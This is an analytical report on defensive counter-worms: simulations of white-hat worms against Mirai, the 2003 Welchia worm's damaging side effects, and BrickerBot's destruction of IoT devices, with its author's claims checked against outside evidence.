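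Yamaguchi wanted a more effective worm that would also remove itself. He gave it a lifespan, a number of steps after which each copy deletes itself, leaving the device immune until its next restart. He also gave it secondary infectivity, the chance that it can take over a device infected with Mirai. The new runs began with Mirai on 12 of the 25 devices (48%) and the white-hat worm on five (20%). The table shows the share of devices each worm held after 1,000 steps, averaged over 10,000 runs.

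| Lifespan, in steps | Secondary infectivity | Mirai, restart after 7 steps | White-hat worm, restart after 7 steps | Mirai, restart after 11 steps | White-hat worm, restart after 11 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 25.8% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.6% | 39.4% | 32.3% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 0.0% | 38.7% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0% | 90.4% | 3.5% | 96.7% | 0.1% |
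| 5 | 50% | 0.0% | 69.6% | 1.1% | 40.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.0% | 69.9% | 0.0% | 37.0% |

A white-hat worm without secondary infectivity failed whatever its lifespan, and Mirai roughly doubled its share. With full secondary infectivity and a lifespan of three or more, the worm almost or entirely eliminated Mirai, but in most of these successful runs it stayed in the network. When devices restarted every seven steps and each copy lived for five, the worm still held about 70% of devices, close to the five-sevenths of each cycle for which a copy is alive. The worm persisted even though each copy deleted itself, because a restart made the device vulnerable again and a copy from a neighbouring device reinfected it.

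One combination came close to Yamaguchi's aim. When the white-hat worm had a lifespan of three and full secondary infectivity, and devices restarted after 11 steps, Mirai fell to 0.6% and the white-hat worm to 2.9%. The result is fragile, since halving the secondary infectivity left Mirai at 32.3%. A worm's author also has little control over how often people restart their cameras, though the author can set the worm's lifespan.

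Yamaguchi repeated the experiment with 36 devices and found similar trends. He concluded that lifespan and secondary infectivity matter more than the number of devices, though increasing the number from 25 to 36 is a limited test of that claim.

### Ordering the worms to leave

Yamaguchi's next design, the Botnet Defense System, put the white-hat worms under central command. It watches a network, sends in white-hat worms when it finds a hostile botnet, and orders them to delete themselves afterwards. *Machine Learning White-Hat Worm Launcher for Tactical Response by Zoning* (Pan and Yamaguchi, 2022) describes a program that decides where to place the first worms. The program sorts a network into heavily infected, clean and uncertain areas. It places worms around the infected areas and along the edges of the clean ones, and uses a trained model to choose positions in the uncertain ones.

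Pan and Yamaguchi report about 30% fewer infected devices overall than with an earlier launcher that did not sort the network in this way, but the advantage is temporary. When Mirai started on 30 of 100 devices chosen at random, the new method cut infections to 12.2% after 100 steps, compared with 18.4% for the old one. After 10,000 steps the figures were 0.97% and 1.00%. They explain that the copies move on their own, so the starting formation breaks up.

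*Botnet Defense System* (Yamaguchi, 2022) deals with devices that the central system cannot detect or reach. Copies of the white-hat worm can pass messages to their neighbours, so an order can travel along an unbroken chain of them, but a copy cut off from the chain never receives it. The paper's illustration shows one such copy next to an infected device that the system has not detected.

He tested this on 100 devices, 20 of them infected. The system sent in ten white-hat worms with a 50% chance of entering an infected device, and each device restarted after 11 steps. At step 10,000, the system ordered the white-hat worms to leave. On a grid where the system could directly reach 10 to 30 randomly chosen devices, white-hat worms with a lifespan of four or five steps removed every hostile copy. The order to leave then reduced the share of devices carrying white-hat worms from at least 87%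 to less than 1%.

The result was weaker on a network with one central section of 36 devices, all reachable, and four outlying sections of 16, each joined to the centre by a single link:

| Lifespan | Hostile copies at the end (20 at the start) | White-hat devices before the order | White-hat devices after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 67.4 | 16.8 | 3.1 |
| 4 steps | 2.8 | 73.3 | 10.4 |
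| 5 steps | 0.0 | 84.5 | 8.2 |

Short-lived worms expired before they could reach the outlying sections, and the hostile botnet more than tripled in size. Long-lived worms removed the botnet, but about eight of the worms remained where no order could reach them. This version is arguably the more useful test, because real networks often have sections joined by narrow links.

Yamaguchi also took his final count immediately after the order to leave, so it does not cover what happens when the devices restart and lose their immunity while their passwords are still weak. With a lifespan of four, nearly three hostile copies remain on average, and few white-hat copies are left to stop them from spreading. Even a completely cleared network can be invaded again. Pan and Yamaguchi had assumed that Mirai invades only once, and Yamaguchi lists repeated invasions as an open problem. One solution he was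 working on is to leave a few white-hat copies in place permanently, which would mean the worm no longer leaves completely when its job is done.

He reports that a prototype worked on 24 Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers. The published figures all come from simulations in which worms spread only between neighbouring devices. The real Mirai tries addresses across the internet, so surrounding an infected area or guarding a border is much less useful against it.

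### What the models leave out

None of these studies measures how often a repair breaks the machine, and the equations count a crashed machine as a repaired one. Suppose the counter-worm in the worked example crashes one in every hundred machines it enters. If both worms start together and spread equally fast, the counter-worm eventually enters all 100,000 machines and crashes 1,000 of them, about 690 of which had never held the hostile worm. The hostile worm would have reached those 690 too if left alone, so releasing the counter-worm may still be worthwhile, depending on what each worm does to a machine.

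Failed repairs would also change the outcome. Shakkottai and Srikant assume that a patch always works. Yang and colleagues let a new virus defeat a patch, but that is different from a patch failing to install properly.

Congestion plays only a small part in most of the models. The basic equations keep β constant no matter how many machines are scanning, but a crowded network slows both worms and everyone else's traffic. Congestion could slow the counter-worm more if it has to fetch a large patch. Welchia fetched patches over busy networks, and its record is better evidence on this than any of the simulations.

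Owners hardly appear in these models. They patch machines during an outbreak, which shrinks the pool of victims for both worms, so leaving them out of a model attributes the effect of their patching to the counter-worm. Owners also wipe computers when they find strange programs, and a machine becomes vulnerable again if they reinstall the old software without the patch. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy's *Encounter-based worms* includes terms for manual patching and removal, but its experiments concentrate on other factors. Yang and colleagues note that Liljenstam and Nicol, who also studied this kind of patch distribution, thought its legal, ethical and technical problems needed solving before anybody used it.

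All of these models also leave out the hostile worm's author. The worm behaves the same way from start to finish, but a botnet's operator can send out new instructions. The obvious response to a counter-worm is to have the hostile worm close the hole after entering, which removes the counter-worm's secondary infectivity. With a lifespan of three steps and a restart after seven, Yamaguchi's worm clears Mirai off the grid without that change, but leaves it on 95.5% of the devices with it.

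## Welchia: the incident record of a worm that installed patches

On 16 July 2003, Microsoft announced a serious flaw in the Windows service that lets a program on one computer call programs on another, and released a patch for it. Working attack code appeared on a public mailing list ten days later. On 11 August the Blaster worm, also called MSBlast or Lovsan, began using a copy of that code to enter computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP.

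Blaster made computers restart, and it was programmed to make infected machines flood the Windows Update address with traffic from 16 August. Microsoft withdrew the address, and the flood did no harm. Microsoft's telephone support was harder hit, with two-hour waits on its free number and 40,000 customers helped, according to Donelan's slides for network operators, *A large-scale view of recent worm attacks*.

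Researchers tracked Blaster by monitoring a block of about 16 million unused internet addresses, which receive hardly any legitimate traffic. In the first hours, the number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes. At the peak, the researchers saw probes from nearly 15,000 different addresses in an hour and about 106,000 in a day. The number of active machines began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak and halved roughly every 12 hours for about four days, as owners patched or disconnected their computers and organisations blocked the traffic.

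Welchia appeared on 18 August, so Blaster's steepest decline was over before the counter-worm existed.

### From ping to patch

Microsoft and several antivirus companies called the new worm Nachi. *Nachi to the Rescue?* (Griffith, 2004), a paper written for a security qualification, describes how a running copy first looked up Microsoft's internet address to check that it was online. It then worked through a block of addresses in order, sending each one a ping, a short message requesting a reply. Welchia attacked only the addresses that answered, whereas Blaster had tried to break in at every address it picked.

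Welchia got in mainly through the flaw that Blaster used, but it could also enter Microsoft web servers through a flaw known since March. As with Blaster, the victim's computer connected back to the attacking one and downloaded the worm, which stopped if it was already installed. Otherwise it set itself up to start with Windows, under names and descriptions that made it look like part of the system. It shut down any program called "msblast" and deleted Blaster's file. If the patch was missing, the worm downloaded it from Microsoft's own site, installed it and restarted the computer. The new copy then started pinging other computers.

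Each copy also checked the computer's clock and removed itself if the year was 2004. The code contained a note saying "2004 will remove myself", in which the author also professed love for his wife and baby and apologized to somebody. The note and the cut-off date suggest that the author meant well, or at least wanted to appear to. Griffith points out that ordinary intruders also patch the hole they came through, to keep rivals out. Welchia also left two new openings on each machine, one of them a file server that required no password.

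Welchia's repair was incomplete. The worm contained eight download addresses, for the English, Korean and two Chinese editions of Windows 2000 and Windows XP, so a computer running a French or German edition got the worm without the patch. It removed only the original Blaster, although two variants were already circulating. It also left open the web-server flaw that it exploited. On 10 September Microsoft announced further flaws in the same Windows service, which needed a newer patch, so a machine patched only by Welchia was open to attack again.

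Some of the patching also went wrong. According to Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm*, the worm "improperly installs" the patch, which may leave the computer vulnerable and may cause trouble when the owner installs the proper version. Microsoft gave no failure rate, though some accounts of Welchia claim that the patch often failed. Microsoft also warned that the patch would not appear in Windows's list of installed programs, so an administrator who checked the list would think it was missing. eWeek's *Return of the Anti-Zombies* adds that the worm's first version did not check whether a Windows 2000 machine needed a larger update first, and that this and other mistakes caused problems on many systems, but it gives no figure.

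### One computer's share of the traffic

Welchia's pings did more harm than its patches. A contributor to NANOG's *Increase in traffic to/from DSL subs since August?* (2003), a discussion among North American network operators, reported infected machines sending more than 500,000 pings an hour, each 92 bytes long. One that Griffith captured on an office network took up 106 bytes, including the network's own addressing. Welchia pinged addresses in blocks of 65,536, starting with the infected machine's own block and three nearby.

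| What one infected computer does | Pings | Data sent | Time taken at 500,000 pings an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps its own block | 65,536 | 6.9 MB | 8 minutes |
| Sweeps its own block and three nearby | 262,144 | 27.8 MB | 31 minutes |
| Scans for a day | 12 million | 1.3 GB | 24 hours |

This comes to 139 pings, or about 118 kilobits, every second. One such machine would barely affect an office network. A thousand of them would send 118 megabits a second, more than a common 100-megabit office link could carry, and every live computer they reached would add a reply. If all thousand were in the same block and sweeping it, each address would receive about two pings a second.

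Small messages also take a lot of processing, because a router (the device that passes traffic between networks) must handle each one separately. Cisco Community, a support site for one of the main router manufacturers, lists high processor load and dropped traffic among the symptoms. Unused addresses, which make up most of a typical block, add to the load. When a ping arrives for an address on a local network, the router has to send a query to every machine there to find out which one owns it, and for an unused address it gets no reply. In *ICMP on Abilene*, a warning to American universities, Pearson (2003), the director of their security information centre, reported that floods of these queries had made some local routers unstable.

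Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* reports that when Welchia made too many PCs in a large company download the patch at once, the downloads brought the network down. David Perry of the security firm Trend Micro told the magazine that "virus writers don't do quality assurance".

Welchia's choice of targets explains why local networks suffered more than the backbone, the long-distance links that join them. Many organisations number their computers from ranges reserved for private use, and messages to those addresses aren't supposed to leave the organisation's network. A copy of Welchia inside such an organisation scanned that network first. Blaster started from a random address about 60% of the time, so more of its probes went out across the internet. Donelan calls Welchia's pattern an "edge effect" and notes that monitors on unused addresses, like the one that tracked Blaster, would miss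 many Welchia infections.

Three days after the worm's release, Abilene, the high-speed backbone linking American universities, was receiving close to 500,000 pings a second, according to REN-ISAC's *Welchia/Nachi and ICMP on Abilene* (2003). Six days later Pearson reported regular peaks of about 450,000. At 92 bytes each, 500,000 pings a second is about 370 megabits per second, spread over all of Abilene's outside connections. Around 3,600 infected machines could produce that if all their pings left their local networks. Pearson called the level extraordinarily high, but the breakdowns he described were in local routers.

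Machines that Welchia had cleaned went on scanning, as the B + G term in the equations predicts.

### The Navy network

Welchia reached the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, a single internal network for the US Navy's offices ashore, on the day the worm appeared. Nearly 97,000 users had moved to the network by then. The worm hit only the unclassified part, at 3:05 p.m. according to a Navy statement reported in Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003).

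The Navy's updated antivirus software had kept Blaster out, but the Navy had not yet installed Microsoft's patch. It tested each patch because earlier ones had caused trouble, and it was preparing to send this one out that same week. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* quotes Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network: "We were erring on the side of caution." An antivirus update that recognised Welchia arrived on Monday night, when the worm was already on thousands of machines.

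Estimates of the disruption vary. Route Fifty says that web services on 50,000 PCs nearly stopped. *Navy command engages info warfare campaign*, a magazine article from later that year, says that the worm disrupted about two thirds of roughly 100,000 computers. An early news report put the disruption at three quarters of the network. None of the three explains its count, but even the lowest figure is about half of the users. The Navy reported thousands of infected machines, so many of the people who lost service were probably using uninfected computers.

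Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reports a partial outage in which many users lost e-mail and internet access, but programs on people's own desktops still worked. Christopher said the worm was contained by Wednesday morning.

In Welchia's defence, the Navy had left the hole open for a month, and a hostile worm with an unfamiliar signature could have entered just as easily and done worse. But there was no Blaster infection for Welchia to remove, and the Navy was days from closing the hole itself. The worm also installed a patch that the Navy was deliberately holding back until it finished testing. Donelan, in a post to NANOG (2003), guessed that perhaps 100,000 identically configured machines on one undivided network with private addresses had suited Welchia's scanning perfectly, though he admitted that he had no inside knowledge.

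Nicholas Weaver, whose later paper with Ellis argues against white worms, made up his mind about defensive worms within three days. On 18 August he joined a discussion on the BugTraq mailing list (Weaver 2003, *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*) that began when David Meltzer predicted the new worm would revive the old debate about good worms. On 21 August Weaver sent the list the report that three quarters of the Navy network was unusable, and wrote that it should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

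Weaver's verdict against counter-worms relies heavily on one news report about one network. A worm that sent a hundredth as many pings would not have overwhelmed the Navy's network, and Welchia did not need to spread quickly because Blaster was already in decline. But a slow worm would work poorly against a hostile one that is still doubling every nine minutes. The verdict is therefore strong for counter-worms that have to be fast, but Welchia provides much less evidence about slow ones.

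### Visas, check-in desks and cash machines

Five weeks later, on Tuesday 23 September, the State Department's system for checking visa applicants against records of criminals and suspected terrorists was unavailable from noon until 9 p.m., Washington time. The department issued no visas until it could check applicants again. Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the worm infected the system itself. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* quotes an internal message to embassies in which the department attributed the outage to "a virus found in the system", and *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reports the same explanation from a spokesperson. Another spokeswoman, Mary Swann, denied that the system was infected. According to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, she said that Welchia had infected Windows computers on the department's unclassified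 network in Washington and that staff had disconnected the visa system as a precaution.

The visa system was down for nine hours in both accounts. Swann's version fits less well with the idea of a helpful worm, because the department shut down a working system to protect it from a worm that was supposed to repair computers. However, an embassy spokeswoman in Seoul said that interviews had continued and that the outage was not a major problem.

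Air Canada had computer problems on 19 August, the day after the worm's release. The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters* quotes the airline as saying that a virus had hit check-in and call centres but not the systems for flight operations. A Canadian broadcaster's report, which a member copied to NANOG (2003), says that the self-service kiosks failed in mid-morning and most flights that day were 25 minutes late. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* names Welchia as the cause. Sobig.F, an e-mail worm, broke out on the same day, but the reports don't link it to Air Canada's problems.

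According to the CBS article, the worm also reached hundreds or perhaps thousands of state computers in Kentucky, including some that handled vehicle registration, food stamps and child support. Rodney Murphy, of the governor's technology office, said the worm did no real damage to a PC, but its scanning could slow one so much that it might as well be switched off.

Diebold confirmed that Welchia had infected some of its cash machines. *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs* (Poulsen, 2003) reports that the worm got into machines running a version of Windows XP at two financial institutions in August. The infected machines scanned so aggressively that the banks' intrusion detection systems cut them off automatically, and many were clean again the same day. Diebold would not say how many machines were involved. It had neglected to install the patch, and explained that a technician often has to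 visit each machine to do so. A Diebold vice president knew of no Diebold cash machines that Blaster had infected. The worm's author probably did not have cash machines in mind, which illustrates Bontchev's objection that the author of a virus cannot know where it will end up.

In the same week, the security firm Symantec raised its threat rating for Welchia from 2 to 4 out of 5. One of its directors, Vincent Weafer, said in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* that the worm was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

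### What happened to Blaster

Researchers watching unused addresses saw the number of scanning machines rise after 18 August, when it should have fallen if Welchia was removing Blaster in large numbers. The rise is weak evidence that Blaster itself grew, because Welchia tried to break in through the same Windows service and some of the machines counted may have been running Welchia. The count then held steady for several months.

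Blaster was still active a year later. In August and September 2004, researchers recorded more than 200,000 addresses scanning in Blaster's manner, with up to 4,100 on a single day, about 4% of the 2003 peak. Internet providers often give a home computer a new address, which inflates the two-month total, so the researchers also grouped the addresses into blocks of 256 neighbours. Of the blocks with infections in 2004, 73% had shown none during the 2003 outbreak. This suggests that Blaster was infecting new machines while owners cleaned or discarded old ones, and that a worm that patched a computer in 2003 did not protect the computer that replaced it.

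Official repair did little better against these remaining infections. Microsoft released a removal tool in January 2004 and reported that it had helped clean eight million computers, yet the researchers' count hardly changed that month. Donelan had already observed that phone calls, e-mails and press coverage had little effect on whether home users fixed their machines. This is the best argument for a counter-worm, since the owners who ignored the warnings were the ones Welchia might have helped.

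### The expiry date

Those same owners were slow to remove Welchia. Brent Van Dussen, a network operator who had tracked the worm since August, estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* (2004) that people had cleaned only 20 to 30% of infected machines. He wrote that after 1 January the rest restarted, the worm removed itself, and traffic finally returned to normal. By his figures, the clock check cleaned at least twice as many machines as administrators and owners had in four and a half months.

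This is one operator's estimate, and he doesn't explain how he made it, but the comparison with Blaster supports it. Blaster used the same flaw and had no expiry date, and it was still scanning in August 2004. The expiry date is the part of Welchia's design with the best evidence that it worked. It also counts against the prediction that authors always lose control of their worms, because it didn't require the author to contact any copy.

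The expiry date was still a crude control. Networks carried the worm for 136 days before the January expiry, and the outages at the Navy, Air Canada and the State Department all came in the first five weeks. The worm stayed on any computer that nobody restarted. Griffith found that it checked for the year 2004 exactly, so a machine that sat unused throughout that year could have started scanning again in 2005. Removal left any installed patch in place, but where the patch had failed or the worm had none in the right language, the computer was unprotected again.

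### Nachi-B and MyDoom

A second version of Welchia, Nachi-B, appeared in February 2004. Ullrich described it in *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*, an entry in the daily diary of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The new version could enter through four flaws instead of two. On some versions of Windows, it patched the flaw that Blaster had used. It also deleted files left by MyDoom, a worm that had spread by e-mail the month before. Ullrich's data showed about 70,000 additional machines scanning for two of the services that Nachi-B attacked.

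Nachi-B's repair was weaker than the first version's. MyDoom arrived as an attachment that people opened, so patching a Windows service couldn't stop them from opening another one. Ullrich mentions a patch for only one of the four holes that Nachi-B used. Incident reports on Nachi-B are much sparser than those on the first version, and they don't show how many MyDoom infections it removed.

### Infections prevented

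Nobody knows how many Blaster infections Welchia prevented. Even the size of the Blaster outbreak is uncertain. The monitor on unused addresses recorded at most 106,000 infected machines in a day, and a service that pooled firewall logs from many sites counted 208,000. Microsoft's figure of eight million is about 75 times the monitor's. Neither method received any probes from nearly 95% of the networks on the internet.

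Incident reports make the problem worse because they record disruptions but not the infections that a patch prevented. An airline notices when its check-in desks stop working, but the owner of a home computer that Welchia patched on 19 August, and that Blaster would have reached on the 20th, had nothing to report. The hundreds of thousands of infections mentioned in news stories usually included both worms. A survey of 19 research universities also combined them, and found that each university had spent an average of $299,579 over five weeks on recovering from Blaster and its variants.

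Welchia may also have hindered Blaster in a way its author didn't plan. Because of Welchia's flood of pings, Pearson urged universities to use filters at the edge of their networks to block the Windows service that both worms attacked. Any network that followed his advice kept out Blaster too, but a warning about Blaster alone had already recommended the same filter.

A survey of a few thousand PCs in late 2003 would have shown how many Welchia had patched, because a patch that the worm installed left a recognisable entry in the computer's event log and was missing from the list of installed programs. The Navy, State Department and Diebold accounts include no such survey. The result would have been an upper limit on the infections prevented, because some owners would have installed the patch themselves before Blaster reached them, as the Navy was about to do.

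## BrickerBot: its author's claims against the outside evidence

During 2017 BrickerBot's operator broke into Linux-based cameras, routers and similar devices that still had their factory passwords. Instead of patching them, the operator damaged many of them so that criminals could not use them in a botnet.

The security firm Radware named BrickerBot after its honeypots were attacked. According to Radware's *“BrickerBot” Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service* (2017), the honeypots logged 1,895 attempts in four days, starting on 20 March. A second variant began within the same hour, used the Tor anonymity network to hide its origin and made more than 333 attempts.

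The attacker got in through Telnet, an old service for logging in to a device remotely, by trying factory passwords until one worked, as Mirai did. BrickerBot then wrote random data over the device's storage, deleted its files and changed its network settings to cut it off from the internet. Radware's honeypots imitate devices without carrying out the commands they receive, so a colleague of the researcher Pascal Geenens gave up his own outdoor camera for a test. Geenens reports in Radware's blog post *BrickerBot* that the camera dropped off the network, did not respond after a restart, and still did not work after a factory reset.

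Since the victims did not go on to attack others, Geenens reasoned that the operator must have had another supply of attack machines. Radware had traced the first wave to a small number of devices, mostly wireless networking equipment running outdated software. The operator later wrote that he had taken over hundreds of thousands of routers on internet providers' networks and used them for "hacking back". If so, BrickerBot also used the routers of people who did not know they were hosting its attacks.

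### Janit0r's case for destroying devices

BrickerBot's operator called himself "janit0r" on a hacking forum. The technology news site Silicon UK reports that the security researcher Victor Gevers confirmed janit0r as its author. Janit0r's fullest statement is *Internet Chemotherapy*, a farewell that he posted on 10 December 2017 and named after his project.

His argument starts with the huge floods of traffic that Mirai and similar botnets sent in 2016. A second alert, Radware's *BrickerBot* (2017), quotes him as saying he had expected these attacks to force the industry to fix its devices, but decided after a few months that conventional means were too slow. He compared bricking to chemotherapy, a harsh treatment that nobody would give to a healthy patient, and said that "the moderate remedies were ineffective".

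Janit0r claimed that he began cleaning up providers' networks in 2015 without destroying anything. He wrote that a flaw disclosed in 2016 left him no choice but to go further. *BrickerBot*, an assessment by the network security company F5, explains that the flaw let attackers anywhere on the internet send commands to affected devices and open them to further access.

BrickerBot's author, janit0r, also presented bricking as a last resort. According to Help Net Security's *BrickerBot bricked 2 million IoT devices, its author claims*, he said the program first tried to secure a device and moved to "plan B" only if that failed. The code he released with his farewell does not support this. LevelBlue's *BrickerBot mod_plaintext Analysis* describes one part that tries to brick the device first, and resets it, shuts it down or forces it offline only if that fails. However, he withheld the part that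 broke in through SSH, the encrypted successor to Telnet, which may have contained the gentler methods.

BrickerBot's author blamed internet providers most. He wrote that they could have solved 99% of problem cases by filtering access to their equipment and separating customers' devices from one another. He urged readers to complain to their providers, refuse to buy devices without security updates, and lobby for safety laws. He also wanted lawsuits that would make device owners, providers or manufacturers liable for the harm insecure devices cause. Silicon UK quotes him as hoping he had bought "another year of time" for governments and the industry.

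Janit0r also said his success was a warning, because if someone with no hacking background could do this, a skilled attacker could do far worse. A demonstration on a few devices would have made the same point without the damage. He would probably answer that Mirai had already demonstrated the danger and too little had changed. The case for destroying devices therefore depends on how many dangerous ones he removed and whether removing them changed what owners, manufacturers and providers did.

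### Ten million devices

Janit0r claimed a running total of 200,000 devices by January 2017, over two million by late April and over ten million by December. Going from two million to ten million would have taken about 35,000 devices a day for more than seven months.

Radware's honeypot records prove that the attacks were real, but they count only attempts on a decoy, not devices destroyed elsewhere. Later in April, Radware recorded 1,118 attempts in 12 hours from at most 15 machines, and another 90 from a single device. It concluded that nobody could assess how far the attacks had spread.

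The US government's alert adds little to this. ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017), from the federal team that handles industrial control systems, relies on Radware's findings and other public reports. It states no information was available about the number or type of attacking devices, and it gives no count of victims.

LevelBlue's analyst called the figure of ten million "an exaggeration". BrickerBot could not brick many of its targets and only restarted, reset or disconnected them. Once the owner got such a device working again, BrickerBot would probably attack it again, and janit0r may have counted both attacks, though nobody outside the project knows how janit0r counted. Repeats could add up quickly, since Radware recorded hundreds of BrickerBot attacks a day on its decoys.

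The analyst also searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found janit0r's message on a few thousand of them, along with "quite a lot" of breached Ubiquiti devices. That search understates the damage because devices that no longer work can't appear in it.

F5 observed that even ten million would be tiny beside the 8.4 billion connected devices the research firm Gartner had forecast for 2017. The comparison is not very informative, because most of those devices were never vulnerable to Mirai, and ten million might have been a large share of the ones that were.

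In January 2018, Allison Nixon, director of security research at the intelligence firm Flashpoint, told Krebs (2018) that she had no evidence of mass exploitation by BrickerBot and that the honeypot operators she spoke to had never seen it. However, Radware's honeypots had recorded it.

A reader signing as DrCry replied to Nixon that BrickerBot attacked only machines that had first probed one of its sensors, so a honeypot that waited to be attacked would miss it. DrCry may have been janit0r, who also signed himself Dr Cyborkian. nyoshimizu, an analyst who unscrambled the released code, found a section that listens for incoming Telnet connections and keeps track of the machines making them, which fits DrCry's account. Janit0r wrote that after Radware published its findings in April, he needed better ways to recognise honeypots. Later versions of BrickerBot may therefore have avoided the kind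 of honeypot that caught the early ones, though that would not show that his total is correct.

The released code can't settle the question either. nyoshimizu found it incomplete and unable to run as published. Janit0r claimed to have collected over 95 gigabytes of device logs and providers' configurations, but nyoshimizu saw nothing in the code that saved them. F5's Justin Shattuck wrote that he would love to review the project's data.

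Outside evidence therefore supports a count in the thousands. The figure of ten million comes only from janit0r, and it probably includes devices that he hit more than once or only knocked offline temporarily.

### Outages at internet providers

Sierra Tel, a provider in rural California, is the best-documented case. Its customers began losing internet and telephone service around 10 April 2017. After early rumours of a botched update, the company announced that it was the victim of a "malicious hacking event".

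Sierra News Online's *No Personal Data Compromised In Sierra Tel Hack* gives Sierra Tel's account of the attack. The attackers reached an open port on one model of Zyxel modem and reset the modems to factory settings, which left them unable to identify themselves to the network. Staff reinstalled the software, blocked the weakness and returned the modems. The modems were disabled but not bricked in the strict sense, since they worked again after the repair. According to SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider*, the repairs took nearly two weeks.

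Sierra Tel did not name BrickerBot. The link comes from janit0r, who contacted the news site BleepingComputer. *US ISP Goes Down as Two Malware Families Go to War* (Dissent, 2017) reproduces part of BleepingComputer's report. In it, janit0r says that BrickerBot was active on the network at the time, but that other malware had just infected large numbers of the modems and might have caused some of the trouble. In his December farewell he described a battle between his botnet and somebody running Mirai, which is consistent with this account but no more precise about who disabled what.

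Another outage linked to BrickerBot hit two state-owned Indian providers, BSNL and MTNL, in July 2017, and counts of the affected modems differ widely. Millennium Post's *BSNL asks Net users to change password after malware attack* (2017) reports nearly 2,000 BSNL modems. A news report reposted by brambedkar59, *Malware affects 60,000 BSNL broadband modems in Karnataka*, gives 60,000 or more in Karnataka alone, citing the company's regional head. Bose, in *Was It "BrickerBot"?*, adds about 10,000 MTNL customers. Janit0r claimed a few hundred thousand modems across the two companies.

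Janit0r publicly took credit at the time for outages that Loeb (2017), on IBM's security blog, dates to 25–29 July. Janit0r later explained that relations between India and China were tense and he feared people would blame China. The worry was reasonable, because Bose still raised the possibility that a hostile state had been testing India's defences.

The symptoms point to more than one attacker. Many modems could not connect, as one would expect from BrickerBot. Others redirected users to advertising and pornographic sites, which suggests criminals who wanted to earn money from working connections. Neither provider said who was responsible. BrickerBot probably caused part of the outage, but the evidence does not show how much.

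Janit0r's other claims have less support:

- **Deutsche Telekom, November 2016.** The SANS Internet Storm Center traced the trouble to attacks on a particular type of modem, and KrebsOnSecurity (2016) linked it to a new variant of Mirai. Janit0r wrote that he had also attacked the modems, deleting the setting that tells them where to send internet traffic. If that is true, his intervention cut customers off too.
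- **Rogers, Canada, January 2017.** Janit0r wrote that a faulty update left an open login on the company's modems, and that the fight with Mirai over them ended with a large number of bricked units. On the Rogers Community Forums (2017), a customer wrote on 20 January that he was connected to his modem by Telnet, and an employee explained that stores were returning their stock for more testing. Neither of them mentioned an attack, and the customer may have been connecting from inside his own home.
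- **Movilnet, Venezuela, August 2017.** Janit0r wrote that a few million mobile phone users lost service after he began attacking devices across Latin America. His account is the only evidence that BrickerBot was the cause.

### Who paid for the damage

The harm fell first on people who had not designed the devices. Sierra Tel's customers queued at its offices to hand in their modems, and the company sent runners to deliver new ones to local businesses. In India, BSNL staff talked customers through resetting and reconfiguring their modems by phone, which Bose notes many of them found hard.

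The attack was meant to punish insecure products, but manufacturers may have gained from it if they charged for the replacements. Sierra Tel used up its stock of 1,500 modems and tried to order 2,000 more from the manufacturer, which could at first promise only 100 because so many other providers needed replacements.

BrickerBot also targeted much more than cheap cameras. LevelBlue's list, taken from the code, includes HP and Ricoh printers, Cisco and Juniper network equipment, and the cards that administrators use to manage Dell servers remotely. Janit0r admitted that logins leaked from some cameras implied that those cameras belonged to airports and "other important facilities". Like the worm authors, he had difficulty knowing what a stranger's machine was for.

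The pressure can work only if the owner learns why the device failed. BrickerBot changed the names of some devices to "HACKED" or left a warning about an unsafe password, but a device with ruined storage can't display a message. Janit0r believed that most providers hid attacks by blaming faulty updates. He called Sierra Tel the most honest provider in the world and complained that it had received little but criticism for telling its customers the truth.

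Some devices did end up safer. Sierra Tel closed the hole in the modems it repaired. Users in India found that Telnet and SSH no longer worked across BSNL's broadband network, which suggests that the provider had begun filtering them. Janit0r claimed to have disabled over a million recorders and cameras, mainly Hikvision and Dahua models, in three weeks from mid-September. He wrote that a huge number of others received updates that had been available for months, but he gave no count.

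Other devices were as vulnerable as before once they were working again. Bose reports that many Indian modems were reinfected as soon as they reconnected, and Loeb warned that resetting a modem left it vulnerable. F5 pointed out that an owner might replace a dead device with one just as insecure. No study seems to have checked what replacements owners bought.

Janit0r's farewell message contains the best evidence against his theory that sabotage would pressure providers into securing their networks. He named BSNL, Telkom in South Africa and PLDT in the Philippines among the large providers that had failed to fix their networks fully after months of sabotage. He took this as proof of negligence, but it also shows that the sabotage had not been enough to make them do so. He wrote that providers in Venezuela had secured their networks quickly, which he attributed to the country's closer surveillance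 of internet traffic.

His conduct after retiring did not help the people he claimed to protect. Members of the forum that archived his farewell reported that a later post on Rogers appeared to contain leaked configurations and a few thousand scrambled passwords. In another post, he claimed to have controlled a British army staff network for almost a year and published the names and keys of its wireless access points. F5 considered the project plainly illegal and complained that it undermined researchers who obey the law.

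### Whether the botnets shrank

Janit0r offered the decline in flooding attacks as his proof. The table sets out the main figures as he summarised them.

| Evidence he cited | Reported change | Why it does not isolate BrickerBot |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai, first quarter of 2017 against first quarter of 2016 | Attacks above 100 gigabits a second down 89%; all attacks down 30% | Mirai's large attacks came in late 2016, so the starting point is too early |
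| Akamai, second quarter of 2017 | No attacks above 100 gigabits a second; all attacks down 28% on the previous quarter | It covers only the attacks that Akamai observed, whatever device sent them |
| Verisign, second quarter of 2017 against the first | Attacks down 55%; peak size down 81% | It does not separate Mirai-type botnets from other sources |
| F5, August 2017 | A lull in Telnet activity | F5 thought that either BrickerBot or Hajime might explain it |
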